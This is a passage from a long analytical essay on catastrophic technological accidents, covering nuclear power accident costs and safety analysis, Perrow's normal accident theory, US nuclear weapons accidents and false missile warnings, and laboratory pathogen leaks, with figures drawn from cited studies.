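| Fukushima | $166 billion | $166 billion | $244–415 billion |
| Fukushima's share of all damage | nearly 60% | about a third | about a third |

The 2016 figure for Chernobyl comes from subtracting Fukushima's cost from the two accidents' combined cost of $425 billion, which the University of Sussex gave in a news article about the research. An article on the website of Yabloko, a Russian political party, had called the 2015 figure for Chernobyl much too low and put the true cost at $500 billion or more.

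The new figure for Three Mile Island matters most for the supposed change around 1980. It includes $100–200 billion for safety improvements that regulators required at other reactors around the world. The 2018 database also puts the cost of a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama at $32–54 billion, again mostly for improvements elsewhere. With these figures, the period before 1980 also includes very expensive accidents. One could reasonably leave out the improvements, because they made other reactors safer, but Three Mile Island would still have cost $10–25 billion, more than any event before 1980 in the 2015 list.

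Changes in reporting may partly explain the lower median. After Three Mile Island the industry probably reported more of its minor accidents, which would reduce the median even if no accident became milder. The 2015 list also relied on English-language sources. Its rate of events per reactor since 1980 is three times as high in North America as in Western Europe, and some of that gap may exist because the sources covered North America more thoroughly. Neither problem can explain the heavy tail, because accidents as large as Chernobyl and Fukushima would have been recorded anyway.

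There is good evidence that a few accidents account for most of the damage, since the tail is heavy in every version of the data. Wheatley and colleagues' 2016 paper attributes 84% of all damage to Chernobyl and Fukushima, and the 2018 database attributes about 80% to those two and Three Mile Island. The evidence that the worst accidents have become worse over time is weak, but the heavy tail may be enough for the argument about catastrophic accidents. If q stays the same, the risk from each reactor falls only as fast as λ, which Wheatley and colleagues think has been roughly level since the late 1980s.

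### What the costs measure

The cost of an accident is a poor measure of a technology's power, because much of the cost depends on how people respond. In the 2018 database, the cost of Fukushima is $244–415 billion, including $160–270 billion for replacing the electricity from closed reactors and improving other reactors, and $14–15 billion for damage to life and health.

Some costly events hardly involved a failure. In 2007 an earthquake shut down the seven reactors at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa in Japan. The plant withstood it well, and the event scored zero on the international scale for nuclear accidents, but lost output and repairs cost $12.6–16.1 billion. A 1999 accident at a fuel plant in Tokaimura cost only $200–300 million, although workers had accidentally started a nuclear chain reaction and two of them died from the radiation.

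The amount of radioactive material released depends less on how costs are counted. In the 2015 list, four accidents (Chernobyl, Fukushima, Three Mile Island and a 1957 nuclear waste explosion at Kyshtym) each released over 100 times as much radioactivity as any of the other accidents with a recorded value. Wheatley and colleagues call such extremes "dragon kings", a term for events so large that they don't seem to belong to the same distribution as the rest. They suspect that beyond a certain point an accident gets out of control and almost always becomes very large.

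This is suggestive, but the test used only 15 accidents, and most events on the list have no recorded release. The value for Three Mile Island is also hard to reconcile with Sornette and colleagues, who describe the release there as small. In any case, two of the four accidents happened before 1980 and two after, so the releases don't show the worst accidents getting worse.

None of these lists directly tests whether more powerful reactors have worse accidents. That would require comparing reactors by size, amount of fuel and nearby population. Similar reactors can have very different accidents, depending on whether the containment holds and which way the wind blows. A heavy tail does show that the harm from an ordinary accident may be a poor guide to the harm the same technology could do in a severe one.

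### Predicting accidents from component failures

Besides the accident record, nuclear engineers use probabilistic safety analysis, which estimates the chance of a serious accident from how often pumps, valves, generators and people fail. An analyst lists the events that could start an accident, traces what would happen if each safety system worked or failed, and multiplies the probabilities along each path. Adding the results for all the paths that end in a damaged core gives the core damage frequency. Further stages estimate how much radioactive material would escape and what harm it would do.

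Suppose, as an invented example, that a plant loses its outside power once in 20 years. It has two backup generators, each of which fails to start one time in 50, and if both fail, the operators have an even chance of restoring power before the core melts. The chance of core damage by this path is:

0.05 × 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.00001 per year

That is once in 100,000 reactor-years. If a flood disables both generators in one of every 100 power cuts, this adds 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.00025 a year, and makes the total 26 times as high.

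Real analyses are far larger. *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) reports that the one for the Leibstadt plant in Switzerland covers more than 200 starting events and 21,730 basic failures, and runs to over 10,000 pages. Even so, nobody can prove that an analysis includes every path to an accident. From 2000 to 2010, the American regulator's models left out 30% of the significant near misses at American plants.

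The frequencies in these analyses are usually between one per 10,000 and one per 100,000 reactor-years. By 2018 the world's reactors had run for about 15,000 reactor-years, so the lower rate predicts 0.15 cases of core damage and the higher rate predicts 1.5. Five cores at commercial plants had been damaged, including the three at Fukushima.

If we count Fukushima as one accident, the total falls to three. The chance of three or more would be about 0.05% at the lower predicted rate and 19% at the higher one. The record is therefore strong evidence against the most optimistic figures, at least as an average for the whole history of nuclear power, but hardly any evidence against the more cautious ones. The predictions look worse for severity. Sornette and colleagues compared recorded losses with those predicted by older safety analyses, and found that the analyses underestimated the frequency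 of events costing over $1 billion by a factor of about 100.

Specialists in the method reply that such comparisons ignore its limited scope. Many analyses cover only normal operation, or only failures that start inside the plant. They usually treat one reactor at a time, although the tsunami at Fukushima hit several. The specialists see the results mainly as a way to find weak points and compare designs. This is a fair defence of the method, but it gives little support for using the numbers as estimates of the total risk. *Comprehensive Empirical Assessment of Nuclear Power Risks* (Sornette and Ayoub, 2022) attributes 95% of the operational risk to external factors, which a narrow analysis could leave out.

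The comparison with past accidents also has a weakness, because it averages over old and new reactors. To see how the risk changed, Wheatley and colleagues used precursors, which are near misses that could have led to core damage. They added up the estimated chance of core damage from each precursor and divided the total by the number of reactor-years. For example, ten near misses with a 1% chance each together count as a tenth of an accident.

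By this measure, the core damage frequency in the United States fell about a hundredfold after Three Mile Island, to less than one per 10,000 reactor-years, which is within the range the safety analyses give. If this estimate is right, reactors have become much less likely to melt down, and a count of expensive events doesn't fully reflect that improvement.

But the method uses safety models to judge how close each near miss came to disaster, so it misses some of the same risks they do. It may also miss rare external events. For Japan, South Korea and India, Wheatley and colleagues estimate a rate of about 1.4 per 10,000 reactor-years without the events of the 2011 tsunami and 13.5 with them. Before 2011, an analyst would presumably have found roughly the lower figure.

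There were warnings before both Three Mile Island and Fukushima. In 1977 a valve of the kind that later failed at Three Mile Island stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 1999, 12 years before Fukushima, a storm flooded part of the Blayais plant in France and cut some of its power supplies.

### What nuclear power replaces

A technology with rare, very large accidents may still be safer overall than the one it replaces. If a country closes its reactors and burns more coal, it trades a small chance of a nuclear disaster for air pollution that kills people every year. Wheatley and colleagues acknowledge that their 2016 estimates leave out the risks of not running reactors.

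By commonly cited estimates, each terawatt-hour of electricity from coal causes around 25 deaths, mostly through air pollution, compared with about one for hydropower and less than 0.1 for nuclear power. A large reactor produces up to 10 terawatt-hours a year, so replacing it with coal would cause up to about 250 deaths a year. The evacuation around Fukushima led to at least 573 deaths, and Wheatley and colleagues expected hundreds more from cancer. A few coal-fired power stations could cause as many deaths in two or three years of normal operation.

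The nuclear figure is uncertain, mainly because of Chernobyl. Estimates of the accident's eventual death toll often assume that even very small doses of radiation cause cancer in proportion to the dose. These small risks can add up to thousands of deaths across a whole continent. But even a much higher estimate would leave the nuclear figure below coal's.

Hydropower accidents also have a heavy tail. In August 1975, the Banqiao dam in central China collapsed after a typhoon. Estimates of the deaths, including those from famine and disease after the flood, range from about 26,000 to more than 200,000. This disaster accounts for most of hydropower's deaths per terawatt-hour. If "catastrophic" means tens of thousands of deaths, replacing dams with reactors might well make catastrophic accidents less likely, even with more reactors.

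A comparison by cost is less favourable to nuclear power. Wheatley and colleagues' analysis of precursors assumes one damaged core per 10,000 reactor-years and an average cost of $100 billion, or $10 million per reactor-year. That is about 0.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, several times less than the harm from fossil fuels and similar to that from wind and solar power. However, the 2018 database gives total losses of $724–1,284 billion. Spread over 15,000 reactor-years, that would be about 0.5 to 0.9 cents per kilowatt-hour, even if every reactor had produced as much electricity as a large modern one. This could remove most of the advantage over fossil fuels. The 0.1-cent estimate is more reasonable if modern reactors are as safe as the precursors suggest and people don't respond to the next accident by closing dozens of undamaged reactors.

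The substitution objection doesn't refute the argument about catastrophic accidents, because more reactors can still mean more reactor accidents even if they also mean fewer deaths from coal. But it does support Wildavsky's point that holding back a new technology can also cause deaths.

How far this reasoning extends depends on how bad the worst accident could be. Fukushima and Banqiao were terrible, but neither came close to threatening humanity. Suppose a new technology saved a million lives a year but might kill everyone. With about eight billion people alive, a one-in-8,000 chance of that each year would cancel the benefit, even without counting future generations.

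## Why complex systems fail, and the record of nuclear weapons

Reactor safety analyses left out some of the ways that accidents actually started. The sociologist Charles Perrow, in *Normal Accidents* (1984), argued that such omissions are unavoidable for some technologies, because nobody can foresee all the ways their parts might interact. If he was right, the operators of these technologies can make serious accidents rarer but can't rule them out. Nuclear weapons are a good test of his argument, because governments had strong reasons to prevent accidents with them and plenty of money to do it.

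### Normal accidents

Perrow starts from the fact that every part of a system fails sometimes, including its design, equipment, procedures and operators. Engineers add backups and alarms to cope with these failures. But occasionally several small failures interact in a way nobody planned for, get past the safeguards and confuse the operators.

In a later encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow counts four failures at Three Mile Island. Three of them had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one of them on its own. Together, the failures produced readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators made things worse by following their training.

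Two properties make such accidents more likely. The first is interactive complexity, meaning that parts affect each other in ways that are hard to foresee or even notice. A chemical plant may use waste heat from one stage to warm an earlier one, so a fault can spread in both directions. Perrow calls the opposite a linear system, such as an assembly line, where a breakdown in the middle won't interact unexpectedly with one near the end.

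The second property is tight coupling, meaning the system has little slack. Steps have to happen quickly and in a fixed order, with few substitutes for anything that breaks, so a failure spreads before anyone can stop it. Perrow sorted technologies and organisations by both properties.

| | Linear | Complex |
|---|---|---|
| Tightly coupled | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, nuclear weapons, military early warning, chemical plants, genetic engineering |
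| Loosely coupled | Assembly lines, post offices | Universities, research firms |

Perrow calls an occasional serious accident "normal" in a system that is both complex and tightly coupled. He means that the accident results from the nature of the system, not that it is common.

Such systems are also hard to manage. Their tight coupling requires central control, because there is no time for discussion and only people at the top can see the whole system. But their complexity requires local control, because the people closest to a strange fault are the most likely to understand it. Perrow doubted that an organisation could have both kinds of control at once.

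Adding backups doesn't always help, because a backup also adds parts and connections. Suppose a plant's only cooling pump fails in one year out of 100. With an independent second pump, the chance of losing both in a year is one in 10,000. But if the controls that link the pumps have a one-in-50 chance each year of a fault that stops both, the plant is about twice as likely to lose its cooling as with one pump. Something similar happened in 1966 at the Fermi reactor near Detroit, where part of the core melted after a metal plate, added as a safety feature, came loose and blocked the coolant.

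Perrow concluded that societies should abandon some systems that could kill hundreds of people at once, or shrink them, or redesign them to be simpler and slower. In his book he recommended giving up nuclear weapons and nuclear power.

His own later evidence weakens the case, however. He accepted that the best-known disasters after 1984, including Chernobyl and the chemical leak at Bhopal in India, were not normal accidents in his sense, because people had made large, avoidable mistakes. He also noted that over 20 years the United States had 17 chemical releases that could have been as bad as Bhopal, where at least 4,000 people died. None was, because the wind, the time of day or something else was different.

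Perrow also observed that most systems that start out complex and tightly coupled become less so as people improve them. Even so, he wrote around 2001 that the growth of air travel guaranteed catastrophic accidents every month. ICAO counted only four fatal accidents on scheduled flights in all of 2025. His theory describes one way accidents happen, but it is little help in predicting how often they will.

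### High reliability

In the 1980s, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, began to study organisations that ran hazardous technologies for years with very few serious accidents, such as American aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres. The psychologist Karl Weick joined in some of this work.

A carrier's flight deck ought to be very dangerous. Jets land about a minute apart at busy times, close to fuel and weapons, and much of the crew is young and will soon move to another posting. The researchers found that officers gave orders as usual in quiet periods, but when work became hectic, decisions passed to whoever knew most about the problem, and even a junior sailor could stop a landing. In air traffic control, colleagues gathered behind a controller handling heavy traffic, watched for anything that person might miss, and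 left when the traffic eased.

These organisations seem to have got round Perrow's management problem by switching between central and local control. Weick thought a strong shared culture made this possible, because people who have absorbed the same priorities can act separately and still work together. He told of a sailor who reported losing a tool on the deck of the carrier *Carl Vinson*. Planes in the air had to divert to bases on land while the crew searched for it. In most workplaces the sailor would have been tempted to keep quiet, but here he received a commendation the next day.

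According to high reliability theory, leaders can prevent accidents by putting safety first, training people constantly, rewarding them for reporting mistakes and having them check each other's work. *Machine Failing*, a 2024 study in the Texas National Security Review, says the US Navy's nuclear carriers and submarines have excellent safety records.

This is good evidence that such organisations exist, but the researchers chose them for their good records. To judge how well these habits work, we would also need to know how many organisations with the same habits still had disasters. Perrow could reply that air traffic control was no longer tightly coupled, since separate lanes and minimum distances between planes give controllers time to correct mistakes. Controllers and carrier crews also practise their real task every day, while nuclear forces can only rehearse theirs.

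The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of accidents and near misses in American nuclear forces. As Perrow recounts, Sagan found that high reliability theory fitted the record worse, even though these forces had strict discipline, generous budgets and obvious reasons to be careful. Training was often ineffective, and organisations often failed to learn from accidents because they were protecting their own interests.

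### Goldsboro and Thule

From around 1960 the US Air Force kept some of its B-52 bombers in the air at all times with nuclear weapons on board, so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all on the ground. On 24 January 1961 the right wing of one of these planes failed near Goldsboro, North Carolina. The plane broke up, three of the eight crew died, and two hydrogen bombs fell out.

Both bombs had their arming switches set to "safe", according to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014). Each also had safety pins, which the crew could remove by pulling cords. As the plane broke apart, it pulled the cords, and both bombs began the sequence that leads to an explosion.

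The first bomb's parachute opened, and it landed almost intact. Parker Jones, a safety expert at Sandia National Laboratories, counted four safety mechanisms on this type of bomb. One didn't work in the air, and the break-up had disabled two more, so only the arming switch prevented a nuclear explosion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013).

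The second bomb's parachute didn't open, so the timer never turned on the high-voltage battery that the bomb needed to explode. The impact with the ground turned the arming switch to "armed", but also broke its contacts. The same type of switch had kept the first bomb from exploding, yet it was vulnerable to the kind of shock that an air crash produces.

Three years earlier, the Joint Chiefs of Staff had called the risk of an accidental explosion negligible, partly because four separate control mechanisms had to operate before a bomb could explode. But the mechanisms were not independent, and at Goldsboro a single structural failure defeated several of them at once.

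The accident at Thule had an even more ordinary cause. On 21 January 1968, foam cushions that a crew member had put near a heating vent caught fire on a B-52 over Greenland. Smoke filled the plane, the crew ejected, and six of the seven survived. The bomber crashed on the sea ice about seven miles from Thule Air Base, and the conventional explosives in its four hydrogen bombs apparently went off, spreading plutonium across the ice. The clean-up took four months and removed 237,000 cubic feet of ice, snow and water, according to the Center for Defense Information's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Accidents* (1981), which reprints the Pentagon's official list of accidents and comments on it.

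The safeguards against fire failed at Thule, but the design of the bombs prevented a nuclear explosion. In this type of bomb, the explosives around the core must detonate in a precise pattern to set off a nuclear reaction. Designers had tried to ensure that a detonation starting at a single point, as in a fire or crash, would not set one off.

Sagan was more concerned about where the plane was. Thule's radar would have given the first warning of a Soviet missile attack. The bomber was there partly to watch the base, so that commanders who suddenly lost contact with it would know whether the cause was an attack or a fault. If the plane had crashed into the radar, or one of its bombs had exploded, commanders would have lost contact with the base just as they would in a real attack. The Air Force had created a new way for the warning system to give a false warning by sending a nuclear-armed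 plane as its backup.

Other precautions also replaced one danger with another. Bomber crews used to remove a locking pin for take-off and landing so that they could drop the bomb in an emergency. In 1957 a B-36 accidentally dropped a hydrogen bomb near Albuquerque while someone was removing the pin. After another accidental drop in 1958, on a family's garden in South Carolina, the Air Force told crews to keep their bombs locked in. The Center for Defense Information says this made accidental drops less likely but made a crash more dangerous.

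### False warnings

An accidental nuclear explosion could kill hundreds of thousands of people, and an accidental nuclear war far more. On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America, falsely showed a massive Soviet missile launch. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, explains that operators had seen false warnings before, but this one had all the signs of a full-scale attack and appeared at several command centres at once.

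NORAD sent up ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post took off without the president. Bomber crews boarded their planes and missile crews went on the highest alert, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. After six minutes, satellites had not detected any missiles, so commanders decided the warning was false.

Officials told reporters that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake. But according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow reached the live displays. NORAD's commander later admitted that his staff couldn't reproduce the failure.

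The following June, NORAD's computers reported first two and then 200 missiles from Soviet submarines. The computers routinely sent other command centres messages reporting zero missiles, and a faulty 46-cent chip had apparently replaced some of the zeros with twos. Bomber crews started their engines. Technicians left the system running to find the fault, and three days later it produced almost the same warning, which led to almost the same response.

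Both times, other sensors showed nothing unusual. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that another false alert was quite possible, but that the people reading the data would keep it from leading to anything irreversible.

In the best-known Soviet case, on 26 September 1983, a satellite system indicated that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty in a bunker near Moscow, had only minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He reported a false alarm, partly because he didn't expect a real attack to involve so few missiles. Ground radars later confirmed that no missiles were coming. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for the flames of a launch.

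Petrov made this decision less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board. A secret American review from 1990 concluded that the United States might inadvertently have put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger" in 1983, as reported in The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015).

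All three cases fit Perrow's theory fairly well. Each involved an interaction that the designers hadn't anticipated, and in the two American cases the trouble came from testing or routine messages, which exist to keep a system working. But supporters of high reliability theory can point out that people checked the warnings against other evidence and reached the right conclusion each time. NORAD had also learned something from 1979 and sent up no fighters in June 1980.

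Sagan replies that the outcome might have been different if a false warning had come during a crisis or while the Soviet Union was testing missiles. This seems right, because the sensor data would then have given the warning more support and people would have had more reason to believe it. The risk of war depends on false warnings and political tension together, and the two may not be independent. In a crisis, each side puts more forces on alert, which gives the other side more activity to misread.

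### Did more weapons mean more accidents?

In 1958 an American diplomat predicted that accidents would "naturally increase" as Western Europe filled up with nuclear weapons. We can check this for the United States using the official list, which records 32 accidents from 1950 to 1980. The most in any year was five, in both 1950 and 1958. The table compares the list with declassified US figures for the size of the stockpile each year. A warhead-year is one warhead in the stockpile for one year.

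| Period | Average stockpile | Accidents | Accidents a year | Accidents per 10,000 warhead-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–55 | 1,100 | 5 | 0.8 | 7.3 |
| 1956–60 | 9,500 | 15 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| 1961–68 | 28,600 | 11 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| 1969–80 | 26,200 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.03 |

The diplomat was right about the next year or two. Between the first two periods, the stockpile grew about eightfold and accidents became more than three times as frequent. Then the stockpile tripled, but accidents became half as frequent. After 1968 accidents almost stopped, although the stockpile was only about 8% smaller. At the 1961–68 rate, there would have been about 15 accidents from 1969 to 1980.

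The Air Force ended the airborne alert flights in 1968, shortly after Thule. The Pentagon cited the accidents, the cost, and the new long-range missiles, which made it less important to keep bombers in the air. Ending the flights probably explains part of the drop in accidents. But the list and the comments on it connect only three accidents, at Goldsboro, Thule and Palomares in Spain, to airborne alert. Accidents also became less frequent in the early 1960s, when as many as 50 to 70 armed bombers were in the air at once.

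The broader explanation is that the military flew its bombs around less. Of the 31 accidents before 1969, 27 involved aircraft. Many happened while crews were ferrying weapons between bases or training, and eight involved the B-47, a bomber that left service in the 1960s. The US had over 1,800 strategic bombers in 1959 but fewer than 400 by 1981. The number of armed flights would therefore be a better measure of exposure (N) than the number of warheads, but no one has published it.

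Most of these accidents also provide little support for Perrow's theory. Engines failed, tyres burst, and planes collided while refuelling. He would call these component failures, which are much more common than system accidents and, he thought, preventable. The last accident on the list, in 1980, began when a repairman in Arkansas dropped a heavy wrench socket, which punctured the fuel tank of a Titan II missile. The fuel exploded hours later and threw the warhead out of the silo.

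Better weapon design is a less convincing explanation for the fall in accidents, because it mostly affects what happens after an accident starts. At first, design changes even made accidents more dangerous. In early bombs, crews kept the nuclear material in a separate capsule until they needed it, so a crash could not cause a nuclear explosion. In the late 1950s the military introduced "sealed-pit" weapons, which were quicker to use because the nuclear material was already inside. Accidents became rarer, but some of those that still happened did more damage. Only the accidents at Palomares and Thule spread nuclear material widely, and both involved sealed-pit weapons.

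After these accidents, American officials set a new limit of one in a million a year on the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion in an arsenal of 10,000 weapons or more. But in the mid-1970s, Sandia's engineers found that they couldn't show how safe some weapons would be in a fire or crash. They identified four types that needed urgent attention, but the Pentagon didn't accept their recommendations until 1979. According to the National Security Archive, senior officials had thought it acceptable to do more studies because no accidental nuclear explosion had occurred.

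The engineer Nancy Leveson (2019), in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, gives most of the credit for this record to simple, conservative design. She describes three principles:

- Isolation keeps stray electricity away from the parts that set off the bomb.
- Incompatibility means that the arming signal is one that an accident is very unlikely to imitate.
- Inoperability means that essential parts stop working in a fire before the barriers around them fail.

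This is a good reason to expect modern weapons to be safer. But it can't explain why there was no nuclear explosion at Goldsboro, because engineers developed the full approach only after Thule.

The official list is also incomplete. *How Many Broken Arrows?* (Maggelet and Oskins, 2014) shows that it grew from 17 accidents in 1968 to 27 in 1977 and 32 in 1980, but omitted four failed launches of Thor missiles in the Pacific in 1962. The William J. Perry Project's *Nuclear Accidents* cites a study that found at least 1,200 American weapons were involved in incidents of some kind between 1950 and 1968. The Air Force counted 125 accidents at Titan II sites from 1975 to 1979, none of which is on the list. Some of the danger may have moved from planes to missile silos, where accidents were less likely to meet the official definition.

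Nukestrat's *Nuclear Weapons Accidents* lists no American accident since 1980 that destroyed or lost a warhead, and reports that bombers no longer fly with live nuclear weapons. In 2007, however, an Air Force crew unknowingly flew nuclear-armed cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana.

Much less is known about other countries. At its peak in the 1980s, the Soviet stockpile was larger than the American one had ever been. The Soviet Union lost several submarines with nuclear weapons on board, but it never published a comparable list of accidents. There is hardly any public information about accidents in China, Pakistan or North Korea. The American figures show that a country can have many fewer accidents without having many fewer weapons, but they aren't evidence that other countries have done the same.

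### More nuclear states

Nine states now have nuclear weapons, and political scientists have long disagreed about whether each additional nuclear-armed state makes the world more dangerous. Kenneth Waltz and Scott Sagan had the best-known version of this debate, in their book *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1995).

Waltz thought that the gradual spread of nuclear weapons might make war less likely, because even a small chance of nuclear retaliation makes leaders very cautious. He was not very worried about accidents. He argued that a new nuclear state would have few weapons and good reason to look after them, since an accident could provoke the retaliation it most feared. A small arsenal is also easier to guard than one with tens of thousands of warheads at hundreds of sites.

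Sagan replied that military organisations, rather than governments, directly control nuclear weapons, and that in the United States their own routines and interests had often worked against safety. He expected many new nuclear states to do worse. They might have weak civilian control of the military, too little money for safety devices, and enemies so close that a warning would leave only a few minutes to decide. They might also keep their programmes secret, which would make it harder for outsiders to point out dangers. UN inspectors in Iraq found a design for a bomb that they thought might go off if dropped.

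In the terms used earlier, Waltz expected each new nuclear state to add little to N, while Sagan expected a high accident rate (λ). Both could be right about accidents with the weapons themselves. But the number of warheads matters less for accidental war, because a state with ten missiles can misread a radar screen as easily as one with a thousand. Each new pair of hostile nuclear states adds opportunities for such mistakes.

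In 2022, India accidentally launched an unarmed cruise missile that landed in Pakistan, another nuclear state. Nobody died, and Pakistan didn't retaliate. The incident provides some evidence for both sides, because Sagan worried about organisational failures like the launch, while Waltz expected nuclear states to show the restraint that Pakistan did.

### Software and loss of control

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, is closer to Sagan. In the 2018 report for CNAS that warned of accidents with complex and opaque technologies, he argued that new military technologies almost always spread soon after they are invented. He also doubted that requiring a person's approval before a machine acts (keeping "humans in the loop") helps much, and thought the benefit was shrinking. He recommended designing systems that recover well from failures and working with rival countries on shared controls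 and ways to report accidents.

The false warnings of 1979 to 1983 are evidence against part of this, because people caught all of them. But those people had independent evidence to check the warnings against, and at least a few minutes to think. If a new system takes away either one, a person who has to approve its decisions may do little more than agree with it.

Leveson worries about accidents that can happen even when every component is reliable. NASA lost its Mars Polar Lander after the landing legs unfolded and produced a brief signal, as engineers expected. As specified, the software treated the signal as contact with the ground, and it turned off the engines too early. In another case, a Navy pilot aimed at the aircraft ahead and tried to fire a dummy missile, as planned. Because an antenna was in the way, his plane's software fired a live missile from a better position instead. No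 part failed in either accident, so a calculation based on component failures would have missed both.

*Machine Failing* argues that both Perrow and the high reliability theorists begin their analysis too late, because they concentrate on how military organisations use a system after it arrives. By one estimate for military aviation accidents, 70–90% of the design decisions that affect safety are made at the concept stage. Armed forces usually buy software in a fixed sequence, from requirements through design to testing, so its users can comment only once major changes have become expensive.

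In 1991, for example, a Patriot missile battery failed to stop an Iraqi missile, which killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. A timing error in the battery's software grew worse the longer the computer ran. Specialists had already written a correction, but they didn't treat it as urgent because they didn't expect soldiers to leave the computer running for so long.

The study's main cases also include an American cruiser's shooting down of an Iranian airliner in 1988 and the USS *John S. McCain*'s collision with an oil tanker in 2017, which killed ten sailors. For contrast, it describes software that developers kept revising with its users, which worked better in the evacuation of Kabul in 2021. A few selected cases can show that poor development contributes to accidents, but not how often.

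*Machine Failing* recommends more of this repeated revision. Leveson thinks it is a terrible way to build safety-critical systems, because engineers should work out what a system must do before building it. For nuclear command, she would permit only the most rigorous methods, use as little software as possible and exclude AI altogether, since nobody can yet show that it is trustworthy enough. Her position is stronger for a launch system, which might be used in war only once. Sailors use navigation software every day and can report a confusing screen long before it causes a collision, but officers can't learn from experience how a launch system behaves in a nuclear war. Even testing and routine messages can go wrong, as the warnings of 1979 and 1980 showed.

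## More laboratories and more operators: accidents with dangerous pathogens

Nine states have nuclear weapons, but about 150 countries have at least one laboratory built to handle dangerous pathogens. These laboratories are a good test of whether more sites and more operators lead to more catastrophic accidents. The harm from a laboratory accident can also keep growing outside the building, because an infected worker can infect other people.

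### How many laboratories there are

Laboratories that work with germs follow biosafety levels from 1 to 4. Level 3 (BSL-3) is for germs that can cause serious or fatal disease, such as tuberculosis. A BSL-3 laboratory has two sets of doors, air pressure low enough that air flows in through the doors, and filters that clean the air before it leaves. Level 4 (BSL-4) is for germs that cause lethal, contagious diseases with few or no effective treatments, such as Ebola. Staff there usually wear full-body suits with their own air supply.

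A pandemic could start in a laboratory below the highest biosafety level, BSL-4. Ebola, which is handled at BSL-4, spreads inefficiently between people. In *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, Merler, Ajelli and colleagues (2013) consider modified influenza viruses the main threat. Researchers often study dangerous influenza strains in BSL-3 laboratories with some extra precautions, known as "BSL-3+". King's College London's *Global BioLabs Report 2023* found 57 laboratories that call themselves BSL-3+, but no international guidance on what the label requires.

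Nobody keeps a complete register of these laboratories. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* (Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues, 2026) cites a recent count of 3,515 BSL-3 laboratories in 149 countries, nearly half of them in the United States, and 110 BSL-4 laboratories in 34 countries. King's College London counted 51 BSL-4 laboratories in operation at the start of 2023, with three under construction and 15 planned, and the World Health Organization (WHO) reported 43. Differences in definitions and search methods probably explain more of the gap than new construction does. The BSL-3 counts differ even more. *Mapping Biosafety Level-3 Laboratories by Publications*, from CSET at Georgetown University, found 57 locations by searching scientific papers, which misses laboratories that don't publish.

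The number of BSL-4 laboratories has clearly grown, though it is hard to say how fast. The Japan Times (2023) compared 69 laboratories with 25 about a decade earlier, but the 69 includes those that countries were still building or planning. The 51 in operation in 2023 were about a third more than the 38 that Merler and colleagues give for 2010–11. *Oversight Without Obstruction* reports that the United States had two BSL-4 laboratories before 1990 and five by 2000. After the attacks of 2001, the country built, started or planned ten more.

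The number of laboratories is also a crude measure of exposure (N) because laboratories vary in size. About half of all BSL-4 laboratories are smaller than 200 square metres, while a few are over 1,000. In *Assessing global pandemic risks from emerging infectious diseases*, Tieman, Oliboni and Campos (2025) assume that the risk of a leak grows in proportion to floor area, since more space allows more experiments and more mistakes. They accept that a larger laboratory might be safer per square metre because it can afford better equipment. Their model compares countries and doesn't estimate how often leaks happen.

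### What the accident records show

*High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* (Manheim and Lewis, 2022) lists 71 events involving pathogens that could serve as weapons or that need similar safeguards. The events include bioterrorism and weapons tests as well as accidents. The accidents range from a 1979 anthrax leak at a Soviet weapons facility in Sverdlovsk, which killed at least 100 people, to infected cattle and missing samples.

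More than a third of the events date from 2002 to 2006, perhaps partly because a campaign group, the Sunshine Project, obtained American records for 2003 to 2006. The list is therefore no guide to whether accidents have become more frequent. Manheim and Lewis think the true number of events is much higher, and note that an earlier search of the medical literature found only three of the 71.

Reviews of published reports have the same weakness. *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) reports 309 infected people, eight of whom died. *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues), which covers the years to 2024, reports 712. Three more years can hardly explain the increase, so the total must depend heavily on how researchers search for cases.

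Both totals are small compared with the number of cases from a single accident in Lanzhou, China, in 2019. Expired disinfectant failed to kill *Brucella* bacteria, which drifted through the air into the surrounding area, and by November 2020 the city's health commission had reported 10,528 cases. As with nuclear accidents, one event can cause more harm than hundreds of ordinary ones. Brucellosis rarely passes from person to person, so the outbreak stayed local.

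Calculating an accident rate also requires a measure of exposure, such as the number of people who work with pathogens. American laboratories must report any release of the pathogens and toxins on a federal list of "select agents". From 2004 to 2010 they reported 639 releases and 11 infections, with no deaths and no further spread. In 2010, 10,639 workers were approved to handle these agents. If that number was typical of the period, about 1.5 in 10,000 workers were infected each year.

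*A Review of Laboratory-Acquired Infections in the Asia-Pacific* shows that the 11 infections were six cases of brucellosis, four of tularaemia and one of valley fever. None of these diseases normally spreads between people, so the lack of further spread is very weak evidence about influenza.

Canada has the most useful record, because the law requires every licensed laboratory to report exposures. *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins* (Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024) counts 361 incidents from 2016 to 2022, in which 781 people were exposed to a pathogen or toxin. Twenty-five of them had a suspected or confirmed infection. The laboratories themselves rated 84% of the incidents as minor or negligible and none as catastrophic.

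| Record | What it counts | Total | Units at risk |
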